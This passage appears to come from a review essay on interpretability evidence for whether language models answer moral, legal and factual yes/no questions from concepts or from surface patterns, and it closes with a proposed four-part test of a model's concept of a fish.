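| Prompts | Ethical share of all listed neurons | Ethical share of the top ten | Median position of the first ethical neuron | Mean layer of ethical neurons |
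|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy, questions about ethics | 5.1% | 10% | 9 | 15.4 |
| Role-play | 5.7% | 10% | 9 | 15.1 |
| Trolley, means varied | 5.3% | 21% | 3 | 15.6 |
| Trolley, people varied | 5.3% | 20% | 3 | 15.7 |

In a random ordering, the first ethical neuron would typically appear around position 13. The median in the first two groups is 9, which is only slightly earlier. But on the trolley prompts, the share of ethical neurons in the top ten is about four times their overall share.

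The overall share of about 5% is hard to interpret because the study used only prompts with moral content. The word list includes "safety" and "rights", so neurons with matching descriptions might make up just as large a share on a prompt about a rental contract.

The ethical neurons were spread widely over the model. Their mean layer was close to 15.5, the midpoint of layers numbered from 0 to 31, with a standard deviation between 7.2 and 7.5 layers. An even spread over all the layers would give 9.2, so the ethical neurons were slightly concentrated towards the middle, but the same may be true of the listed neurons as a whole. These figures describe only activity. Dasdan and colleagues did not measure how much any neuron contributes to the output, so the study can't show how influence is distributed over neurons or layers.

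Much of the trolley result depends on one neuron in layer 16. Its description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, and it ranked in the top ten on all 31 trolley variants. When Dasdan and colleagues relabelled it as non-ethical, the median position of the first ethical neuron moved from 3 to 6 in one trolley group and to 7 in the other. The excess of ethical neurons in the top ten fell from about fourfold to twofold.

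This neuron looks like the features in the pattern hypothesis because it is highly active no matter how the trolley is diverted or who is on the tracks. So does a layer-2 neuron that responds to certain letter sequences and was among the five most active non-ethical neurons on 25 of the 31 variants. But Birardi found almost no correlation between a feature's activation and its influence, so neither neuron necessarily affects the verdict. One could test this for the layer-16 neuron by ablating it and asking for a yes/no answer. If the ablation changed D by the same amount on every variant, the neuron would contribute to a fixed leaning.

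### What changes with the wording of a dilemma

Other neurons near the top of the lists change with the wording of the prompt. One described as "Override" was prominent when the trolley could be diverted by a software override, and one for forks and branches was prominent when someone sabotaged the rails. Most of these neurons are in layers 0 to 2, where they may be responding to individual tokens. A layer 22 neuron for pulling levers or triggers was among the five most active non-ethical neurons on 7 of the 16 prompts that vary the people, all of which mention a lever. It was in the top five on only one of the 15 prompts that vary the means.

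Transluce also groups neurons with similar descriptions. On the plain lever dilemma, the largest groups were about medicine and science, railways, mathematics and law, and the largest group about ethics ranked eighth. A group about sport was among the ten largest on 8 of the 17 prompts in the first set, including prompts unrelated to sport.

Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of a prompt determines which features dominate, and the model then produces its answer within that frame. If so, the answers would be pattern-based in the looser sense, because they would depend on cues that incidental wording can change. However, the medical, legal and numerical features may be part of a sound judgement about those kinds of cases. For example, weighing five lives against one involves counting, and a neuron that helps with counting would probably have no ethical words in its description.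 Dasdan and colleagues raise this alternative, and their data can't rule it out.

The ethical neurons don't simply respond to moral words in the question. When a prompt asked the model to rank moral principles such as care and fairness, the first ethical neuron didn't appear until position 78. The trolley variants contain almost no words from the list, yet the median position of their first ethical neuron was 3. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that these neurons respond to choices about concrete harm to identifiable people. But the first ethical neuron was at position 2 for a question about the United States' role in the world, which puts no identifiable person at risk. The scores also cover the model's own response, so the neurons may have been reacting to moral words that the model had just written.

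The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley responses and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It advised against intervening only once, when the choice was between five wealthy people and one homeless person. The verdicts and the neuron lists come from different runs, so readers can't check which neurons were active when the model reached a particular verdict.

The lists also vary between runs. Two prompts that differed only in spacing shared just six of their ten most active neurons. The study used one model and one response per prompt, so it is most useful as a source of hypotheses and test cases. It provides no direct evidence that the answers are pattern-based or concept-based, because it never tests how changing a neuron affects a verdict.

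### Framing that a model represents but does not use

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) measures representation and use separately. It compares the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model, with the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. The test set has 100 moral dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. The researchers wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each event, then measured D on a question about whether the actions were justified.

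| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average D for sympathetic minus D for condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version had the higher D | 51% | 83% |
| Largest cosine between the framing direction and w | 0.05 | 0.31 |

In the tuned model, D averaged about −12 for the condemning versions and +0.1 for the sympathetic ones, so the framing moved the typical verdict from a firm "No" to a near tie. In the pretrained model, the probe detected the framing almost as well as in the tuned model, but the framing had no measurable effect on D, so "unused" in the title applies only to the pretrained model.

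The pretrained model may have been continuing the text rather than answering the question, in which case D might not respond to anything in the story. The 95% confidence interval for the model's average shift was −0.09 to +0.16, which implies that D typically changed by only about 0.6 on a single dilemma. One could test the model with simple factual questions about the same stories. Whether D follows the correct answers would help show if it is insensitive only to framing or to the story as a whole.

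The researchers explain the difference between the two models with the cosine in the last row, which compares the framing direction with w, the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No". The framing direction is the average state at the final position for the sympathetic versions minus the average for the condemning ones. The closer it is to w, the more directly the framing affects D. In the tuned model, the cosine stays below 0.05 up to layer 22 and peaks at 0.31 in layer 25. In the pretrained model, it never exceeds about 0.05.

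A small cosine doesn't prove that a model ignores the framing, because later layers can read one direction and write along another. The tuned model is itself an example. The researchers found the four directions that capture most of the variation in how the two versions of a dilemma differ. They then removed different directions from the state and measured how much the effect of the framing on D shrank:

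| Layer | w removed | Four framing directions removed | Same four, after taking out their overlap with w | Most effective of 20 random sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, the cosine is still close to zero and removing w has little effect, but removing the framing directions removes most of the shift in D. The model is therefore using information that does not yet point towards either answer. By layer 28, much of this information lies along w. The researchers seem to have derived the framing directions from the same 100 dilemmas, so removing these directions might reduce the shift less on new dilemmas.

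Patching also indicates that the tuned model uses the framing. Copying the final position's state at layer 20 from the condemning version of a dilemma into the sympathetic one moved D 89% of the way to its condemning value. The reverse patch moved D only 52% of the way to its sympathetic value. These figures exclude the 17 dilemmas where the framing changed D by less than 2. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the tuned model's general leaning towards "No", which makes D easier to push in that direction.

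Part of the mechanism is in a few attention heads. Setting ten heads in layers 23 to 25 to their average output reduced the shift from 12.2 to 5.0, while doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The remaining 5.0 must come from other parts of the model, which the researchers did not identify.

All ten tuned models that the researchers tested had the shift, which ranged from 3.6 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.8 in Qwen-2.5-32B. Llama's shift was less than a third as large as Gemma-3-4B's, but its peak cosine was almost as high (0.25 against 0.31), so the cosine is a poor measure of how strongly framing affects the verdict. The researchers tested only one pretrained model, so it is unclear how common it is for the framing to be readable without affecting D.

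### Does the framing direction represent justification?

The tuned model clearly uses something that differs between the sympathetic and condemning versions. It may use a representation of whether the action was justified, or it may only detect whose side the narrator is on.

The simplest version of the second explanation, that the model responds to a positive tone, doesn't fit the data. The researchers wrote positive and negative descriptions of things like food and music, each followed by the same question about justified actions. At layer 25, the difference between the positive and negative descriptions had a cosine of about zero with w. The researchers also wrote ten dilemmas whose two versions matched in style, length and emotional vocabulary. The average shift was still +10.8, close to the result for the full set.

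In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the sympathetic version did not have the higher D, and in 15 of these that version was the wrongdoer's own account of a terrible act. The model may have been judging the act itself, because these accounts should have made it more lenient if it only followed the narrator's point of view. However, such accounts can also contain cues of guilt. In one sympathetic version, the narrator calls his own act a sin.

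The two versions of a dilemma can also differ in the facts they include. In the sympathetic version of one *Attack on Titan* dilemma, the attacker explains that other nations have agreed to exterminate his people. The condemning version is told by a refugee boy whose home and family the attack destroys. Two people who read different versions might reasonably reach different verdicts, so a large shift in D is not evidence that the model relies on surface cues.

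The comparison with other word pairs gives weaker evidence for a concept of justification. The researchers replaced "Yes" and "No" in the cosine with other opposites. The peak was 0.17 for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but only 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified", even though the question is about justification. The unrelated pair "north" and "south" reached 0.05. By layer 25, the framing direction may mainly represent that the answer will be "Yes", whatever the reason.

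*Decoded but Unused* is good evidence that a tuned model's verdict can depend on content through a limited number of heads and directions, which counts against a rigid answering pattern. It is weaker evidence that the content includes the relevant concept. The abstract versions had an average D of about −8, so the model also leans towards "No" on these often violent stories. These comparisons between paired prompts, like patching in general, can't show how much of that −8 comes from constant features.

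### Steering along moral directions

Steering a model along a concept's direction also tests whether the concept can affect an answer. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered seven pretrained and seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into the partly distinct concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

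For each concern, they collected around 200 one-sentence scenarios. They averaged the model's states at the final position over these scenarios and subtracted the average for comparison scenarios, such as ones where someone breaks a social convention but not a moral rule. This gave one direction for each concern at each layer.

Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern provided a check on whether the directions were more than a product of the scenarios. All five directions distinguished the posts in every pretrained model, but only weakly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pretrained model with the clearest separation, the average AUC was 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the layer where each direction worked best on these posts. However, long, informal posts are a hard test for directions derived from single sentences.

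For the steering experiments, they added a direction to the final position's state at one layer and had the model rate statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure small changes, they used the expected rating,

S = Σ t · p(t), summed over the ratings t = 1 to 5,

where p(t) is the model's probability for each rating. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, S for the matching statements changed almost linearly with the steering strength.

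The changes were modest at strengths that did not impair the model's general performance. In the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42, so adding a vector 20% as long as the typical state would raise the rating by about 0.28 points. In the pretrained version, the slope was 0.41, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.08 points.

In Mistral-7B, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was much larger after tuning. But the pretrained Qwen models responded two to four times as strongly as the tuned ones. These results make it harder to generalise from Gemma-3-4B to the claim that models start to use moral representations only after instruction tuning. They don't contradict the Gemma result, because steering shows how a model responds to an added signal, not whether it uses the signal that ordinary text produces. A pretrained model might respond to a strong artificial signal and still be unaffected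 by the framing of a story.

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into smaller parts for four of the models. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features closest to a direction had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself, so a few features are enough to change the ratings.

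These features match the moral directions best at different layers in different model families. In both Llama models, the match is closest around layers 15 to 19 of 32. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it is closest in the early and late layers, and in Qwen3-30B, it is closest in the last layers. Even if the match measured influence, the claim that early or middle layers dominate would fit some of these models better than others.

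Yu and colleagues conclude that models have structured representations of moral concerns that affect their output, which favours the view that models answer using concepts. But the directions could instead represent topics. Scenarios about authority probably mention bosses, teachers or officials more often than the comparison scenarios. Pushing the model towards that topic could then raise its ratings for statements about the same kinds of people, without any judgement about what is right.

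The researchers also tested steering on a questionnaire about personal values and a question about political views. Steering towards loyalty, authority or sanctity shifted the answers in a conservative direction, consistent with studies of people. For the values questionnaire, they scored each value relative to the model's other ratings, so a general push towards high ratings can't explain those results. Topic associations could still explain part of them, since texts about loyalty and authority may also express conservative views more often. All of these tests used ratings, and it is unclear whether steering of this strength would often reverse a yes/no verdict on a particular action.

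### Legal verdicts as interactions between phrases

Another method is to start with the answer and find which parts of the text it depends on, rather than test whether a given direction affects the answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for criminal cases in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The model has to name Andy's offence, and the correct answer is assault.

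They divide the case into phrases and run the model on versions with different phrases masked. For each version, they compute the log-odds of the answer,

v = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the model's probability of "assault" (they sum these values if the answer has several tokens). If the only possible answers were "Yes" and "No", v for "Yes" would be the same as D.

An interaction is the part of v that requires several phrases together. For two phrases a and b, it is

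I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

where each term is the score with only those phrases visible. If v is 0 with neither phrase, 1 with only "with an axe", 0.5 with only "bit" and 2.5 with both, the interaction is 1.0. For a set S with more phrases, the formula becomes

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The full method also has a second kind of interaction, which contributes when at least one of its phrases is visible.

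An input with ten phrases has 1,024 masked versions, and the interactions reproduce the model's score on every one. Interactions could match any set of 1,024 scores this way, because there are at least as many possible interactions as masked versions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take the match as a partial guarantee that the interactions correspond to the patterns the model uses. Their more convincing argument is that most of the interactions are close to zero, so a much smaller set of them describes the model's behaviour well.

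Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases:

| Label | Meaning | Examples for Andy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Directly supports the judgment | "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured" |
| Irrelevant | Does not directly support it | "morning", "had an argument" |
| Forbidden | Sensitive and misleading, such as another person's acts | "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring", "death" |

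An interaction that needs all its phrases counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For the other kind, the reliable part is the proportion of relevant phrases. The final score is the share of reliable effects,

reliable share = Σ |reliable effects| / Σ |all effects|.

Chen and colleagues tested both legal models, such as SaulLM, and general ones, such as Qwen2.5. They report that over half of the interactions are clearly unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment is right. The models used irrelevant phrases, the acts of the wrong person, and details about people's identity that should not matter. The researchers compare this to a bag-of-words model, which registers which words appear but ignores their order. Their conclusion favours the looser version of pattern-based answering.

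The way they count forbidden phrases is open to question, because a careful reader can produce the same interactions. Suppose that the maskable phrases are two whole clauses, "Bob hit Charlie with a shovel" and "Charlie died", while the account of Andy's attack stays visible. If the reader sees only the death, they may suspect that Andy caused it and consider assault too mild a charge. Once they also see what Bob did, they return to assault. Their scores might be as follows:

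| Visible clauses | Score for "assault" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Only Bob's blow | 2 |
| Only the death | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

The death alone then has an effect of −2, and its interaction with Bob's blow is 2 − 2 − 0 + 2 = +2. Both effects count as unreliable because they contain forbidden phrases. They cancel out, so the verdict on Andy doesn't change, but their absolute values add 4 to the unreliable total. The method would therefore rate this reader's reasoning as less reliable, even though they attributed the death to the right person.

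Chen and colleagues also found many interactions that cancel each other out, which they regard as mostly noise. Some of these interactions could be corrections of this kind. The objection is weaker for a word such as "morning", which a careful reader would not need in any version of the case. Masking may also contribute to the problem, because it replaces the embeddings of hidden words with learned values and so gives the model an input unlike any real text.

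The decomposition uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't show which features carry an interaction or which layers they are in. It also can't distinguish a model that represents who did what from one that reaches the same scores by adding up word associations. A more direct test would be to delete everything about Bob and about Charlie's death from the case. If the score for "assault" hardly changed, the model would be keeping Andy's acts separate from Bob's, at least in this case. A large change would be strong evidence that Bob's acts affect the verdict on Andy.

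## What the evidence implies about conceptual understanding

A sceptic could use the pattern hypothesis to argue that models don't answer yes/no questions from concepts:

1. A few features hold most of the influence on the answer.
2. These features barely respond to what the question says.
3. An answer that rests on a concept must respond to what the question says.
4. Therefore, the model does not answer from the concept.

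The conclusion doesn't follow. In the earlier example with three features, the two constant ones have most of the absolute influence, so all the premises are true. But the model answers every question correctly because of the third feature, which may well represent the concept.

The sceptic could instead claim that a few features account for most of the variation in D. If those features barely respond to the question, D barely changes, and the model will usually give the same answer to everything. The exception is when D is close to zero, because a small change can then flip its sign and change the answer. Suppose one feature contributes between +2.9 and +3.1 while everything else adds up to −3.0. D then ranges from −0.1 to +0.1, so a variation of about 3% in either direction in one feature determines every answer.

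A valid argument would start from the premise that D stays about the same when the correct answer changes. That premise is roughly true for GPT-2 Large, which chose option "A" almost regardless of the question. It is false for the six models that compared two numbers, which favoured the correct answer at least 98% of the time.

### Where the premises hold

The evidence is mixed on whether a few features hold most of the influence. Single neurons can determine GPT-2's choice of letter, but Patel and colleagues' graphs of Gemma-2-2B needed hundreds of features to cover 70% of the influence. Finding a small circuit doesn't settle the matter, because another search can find a different one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes repeated searches in GPT-2 for a small set of connections that can perform a task while everything else is masked. With a penalty for reusing connections, the searches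 found several circuits with little in common.

Some of these circuits may not matter in the intact model, since the search rewards any set of connections that can do the task alone. An existing search method found more consistent circuits when they had to match the model's whole output than when they only had to perform the task. The results are therefore better evidence that a model could use several routes than that it normally does so.

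The influential features behind answer biases barely respond to content, but the circuits for comparing numbers and choosing among options contain influential components that do. Researchers can easily overstate how little influential features respond to content, because a feature that follows a concept across different wordings also looks stable if only the wording changes.

If a model uses a concept to answer a question, its answer must depend on the question's content, but not every feature that contributes to the answer has to. The part that makes the model produce "Yes" or "No" rather than a name can be the same on every prompt. When the question is whether something is a fish, a default "No" can also be equally active for a whale, a trolley and a sonnet, even if the model uses its concept of a fish to determine when to suppress that default.

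The sceptic's better argument is that the features that respond to content follow surface cues instead of the concept. Whether this is right depends partly on what it takes to have and use a concept.

### A representation that causes the answer

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from a philosophical view of understanding as a grasp of connections. They distinguish three forms:

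- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. A whale feature would activate for whales in any language or description.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features through facts, such as that whales are mammals.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a general procedure, such as one that classifies any animal by its anatomy.

Their example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature activates on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it (sensitivity), and it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present (specificity). It also affects the output. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge.

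Beckmann and Queloz, drawing on work by Yetman and Williams, add that the model must use the feature in a way that explains the model's successes. The intervention on the bridge feature is weak evidence of this, because the activation was far outside the normal range and led the model to make a false statement. For the whale question, one would need to show that a feature for fish, at its normal strength, helps the model answer correctly.

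A network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello comes closer to conceptual understanding. Using linear probes, researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly. When they changed its representation of a disc, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

One objection is that a property can be readable from a system that doesn't represent it. For example, a trained classifier could find jet streams in the state of a climate model that has no variable for them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is readable in a simple, linear form, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that changing the representation changes the model's moves. The last point is the most convincing because probes often detect information that a model doesn't use.

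### Consistent application to new cases

Another account is that someone who has a concept can apply it correctly to new cases. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any interpretation a person might have,

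if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

We normally assume that someone who can define a fish will also classify a trout correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers the keystone questions, which are the ones we would use to test whether a person understands the concept, but still gets other questions about it wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. In one follow-up task, they answered yes/no questions about whether an example was an instance of the concept. For concepts they had defined correctly, the models got about 27% of these answers wrong, an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

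The models did much better than chance, but much worse than the definitions they gave would suggest. The test included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the rates may no longer be typical. Some errors may also be disagreements, because experts had to judge whether Reddit posts showed psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, and reasonable people could differ.

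A wrong classification doesn't show that the model lacks the concept internally. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" in a poem, and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. It could have had a usable representation of rhyme that didn't determine which word it wrote. If understanding a concept means applying it consistently, this is a failure of understanding. If it means having the right internal representation, one would have to look inside the model to find out whether GPT-4o understands rhyme.

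### Connections between concepts in a medical diagnosis

The third account requires a concept to have the right connections to other concepts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates this with a graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly elevated liver enzymes. The model has to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

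The main path from the features for the prompt's words to those for "visual disturbances" runs through features for preeclampsia, a word that does not appear in the prompt. If the model had only associated words, one would expect direct edges instead. Other features represent disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, which would also explain some of the symptoms. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

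The intermediate step alone is not strong evidence of understanding, because two memorised associations in a row would produce the same path. Pregnancy features were the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, with the other symptoms contributing much less. A model that had only learned "pregnant, high blood pressure, therefore preeclampsia" might produce a similar graph. The intervention is more informative because it shows that the answer depends on which diagnosis is active, and that the alternative diagnosis leads to a symptom that fits it.

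Queloz and Beckmann claim only that the graph supports trust in this type of diagnosis in this type of case. Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a less clear example, the prompt described a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The features for acute coronary syndrome contributed to that answer but received only weak input from the listed symptoms. It was unclear whether the model compared the possible diagnoses at all.

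The preeclampsia prompt also isn't a yes/no question. If the question were "Should we ask about visual disturbances?", the symptom would already be in the text, and a direct association between pregnancy, blood pressure and vision might be enough for a "Yes". We can't tell from the original graph whether the model would still infer preeclampsia before answering.

### Several mechanisms for one judgement

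Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to each answer. They propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". This means features and connections that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliably correct answers when they determine the output. The circuitry must meet four conditions, each of which can fail. For the whale question, the failures might look like this:

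| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The circuitry is present | Nothing in the model distinguishes fish from other sea animals |
| The question activates it | It works for "Is a whale a fish?" but stays inactive for "Do whales belong to the fishes?" |
| The model applies it correctly | It processes a trout mentioned earlier in the prompt instead of the whale |
| It controls the answer | It contributes −3.5 to D, but a bias of +4.0 outweighs it |

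All four failures could produce the same wrong "Yes". Studies that Queloz and Beckmann cite found examples of the fourth. In a task on balancing parentheses, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. When a model judges logical arguments, a circuit that tracks their validity competes with mechanisms that respond to whether their statements are plausible. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument if it contains the premise "All apples are vegetations".

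On their view, a sceptic could also make two mistakes. The first is to find a crude heuristic behind an answer and conclude that the model doesn't understand the question. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. The second mistake is to find one sound circuit, see that it is inactive on another question, and conclude that nothing else in the model could answer that question properly.

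A model's understanding can vary between questions about the same subject. Near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough, the Othello network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board. A GPT-2 model that reliably classified film reviews used actors' names as a shortcut, and replacing a name often reversed its classification. Its correct answers on ordinary reviews would not have revealed this.

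This view makes it hard to show that a model lacks understanding by examining its internals. If any combination of components may constitute understanding, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers can't search every combination. A claim that a model understands something therefore needs to state the range of cases it covers. If the model fails on many of those cases, the sceptic is right to deny that it understands the subject over that range, even if suitable circuitry exists somewhere in the model.

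Merullo and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, removed parts of models that seem to matter only for a few inputs. The models became worse at reciting text verbatim and answering questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer from a supplied text. A correct "No" to a factual question, such as the one about the whale, may therefore depend on specialised, memorised connections. A sceptic may call this recitation, but Beckmann and Queloz would still count a learned connection between whales and mammals as a form of understanding if it links two real concepts. They would not count it as a grasp of the principle behind the classification.

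### Judging by behaviour alone

Belief can also be defined without reference to internal features. On the view philosophers call superficialism, a system's beliefs consist of stable patterns in what it says and does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) applies a limited version of this view to choices between two options. In one set of choices, the options are drugs that the prompt rates as low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option is better than the other in at least one respect, so every choice involves a trade-off.

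They tested four model families (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning. For each model and theme, they fitted priorities to the choices on 400 problems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + Σ β_f d_f,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is how many levels better A is on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The left side is the equivalent of D for "A" and "B", and β_0 is a constant leaning towards "A".

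Suppose β_0 is 0.2, efficacy has a weight of 1.0, and safety has a weight of 0.7. If A is one level better on efficacy, B is two levels better on safety, and the two are equal on everything else, the sum is 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.2. The model would choose A about 45% of the time, so the formula predicts B, mainly because of safety.

The models' choices depended on the content of the options. On new problems, the fitted priorities predicted 80.4% of the choices. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate, and one that only counted the attributes on which each option was better was 17% less accurate. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, it appeared as the main reason in the models' output in at most 0.3% of cases.

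The models' stated reasons were a poorer guide to what drove their choices. They matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution in 61.0% of cases, but this overstates their accuracy, since a model could often name the right attribute by citing any point in favour of its choice. In some of the mismatches, two attributes had nearly equal contributions. But in 314 cases where the stated and fitted reasons differed, removing the fitted reason from the prompt changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one.

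Freedman and Toni claim only that the models have a weak form of belief, limited to these decisions. The priorities vary somewhat with the order of the prompt and between repeated samples, and the models can only partly report them. The experiments also don't show that the priorities connect to anything else the models seem to believe, or that they apply outside artificial comparisons.

This evidence rules out a rigid pattern in these choices but not word association. A model that had learned to favour "high" next to "safety" could give the same fitted weights as one that weighs the risk to patients. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who relies on the answers has to care about the difference, though a superficialist might not as long as the behaviour is stable. If a doctor asks about an unusual case, she can't tell from the model's past accuracy whether it is tracking the disease or something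 that usually accompanies it. The film reviews illustrate the problem, because the model's behaviour was stable until someone changed the names.

### People also answer by pattern

Most people probably answer the whale question from memory, without thinking about gills or lungs. Psychologists have also found that people who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism discover large gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain it. If using shortcuts ruled out understanding, we would often have to conclude that people don't understand either.

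The sceptic can answer that people are able to notice and override a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz make this point themselves, adding that people look for a few principles that explain many facts. Human abilities also tend to occur together. For example, someone who can explain how to add two numbers usually adds them that way, at least when working carefully. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its internal computation was different. A model's explanation is therefore weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than a person's would be.

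How much this difference matters depends on what one compares. A single forward pass is more fairly compared with a person's immediate response, because the model cannot write down an answer and reconsider it. Models that write out their reasoning can do some of this checking. Venhoff and colleagues, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, found that a base model could already perform steps such as planning, checking and backtracking. When a simple classifier chose the next step, the base model closed most of the gap to a fully trained reasoning model.

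The comparison with people shows that using patterns does not by itself rule out understanding, but it is not evidence that a given model has the concept as well as the pattern.

### A four-part test for one concept

One could separate the hypotheses by testing a single concept, such as being a fish, with the three kinds of change described at the start and with new cases. The questions should use animals that the model can describe correctly in other settings, and half of them should have the correct answer "Yes". Subtracting the average D would reduce the effect of a constant leaning toward "Yes" or "No".

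1. *Reword the question* without changing its answer, as in "Do whales belong to the fishes?"
2. *Reverse the correct answer with a minimal change.* One can replace "whale" with "trout", or keep the whale and ask "Is a whale something other than a fish?" The set should include jellyfish and seahorses, whose names are misleading.
3. *Alter the representation of the concept.* One finds the direction that separates fish from other animals, using animals that don't appear in the test. One then moves the whale's state along it to the value typical of fish, before later tokens have read it. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.
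4. *Try new cases.* The prompt describes invented animals, some with gills and fins and others that live in the sea but breathe air and nurse their young.

| Test | Fixed pattern | Word association | Concept of a fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | D stays about the same | D may shift with the words | The sign of D stays the same |
| Whale replaced with trout | D stays about the same | D rises, since "trout" and "fish" often occur together | D changes from negative to positive |
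| Jellyfish and seahorse | Same answer for both | "Yes" for the jellyfish, probably "No" for the seahorse | "No" for the jellyfish, "Yes" for the seahorse |
| "Something other than a fish" | D stays about the same | D changes little, since the main words are the same | D changes sign |
| Altered representation | D hardly moves | D may move, but answers about gills do not | D moves towards "Yes", and so do answers about gills |
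| Invented animals | Same answer for all | "Yes" for most animals that live in water | The answer follows the anatomy |

Asking about gills tests whether the altered direction represents more than a tendency to say "Yes" or an association with the word "fish". When asked whether the animal lives in the sea, the model should give the same answer before and after the intervention, since whales and many fish both do. If that answer changes too, the intervention has probably altered more than the concept.

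A mixed result would also be informative. If D moves in the right direction on every test but often has the wrong sign, the model probably represents the concept, but the representation has too little effect on the answer. If altering the representation changes the answers for familiar animals but the model fails on invented ones, it may have learned which animals are fish without learning a rule it can apply to others. If the model succeeds on invented animals but altering the same direction doesn't change its answers about them, it may be using a different mechanism for them. Testing that would require finding a new direction from other invented animals and repeating the intervention.
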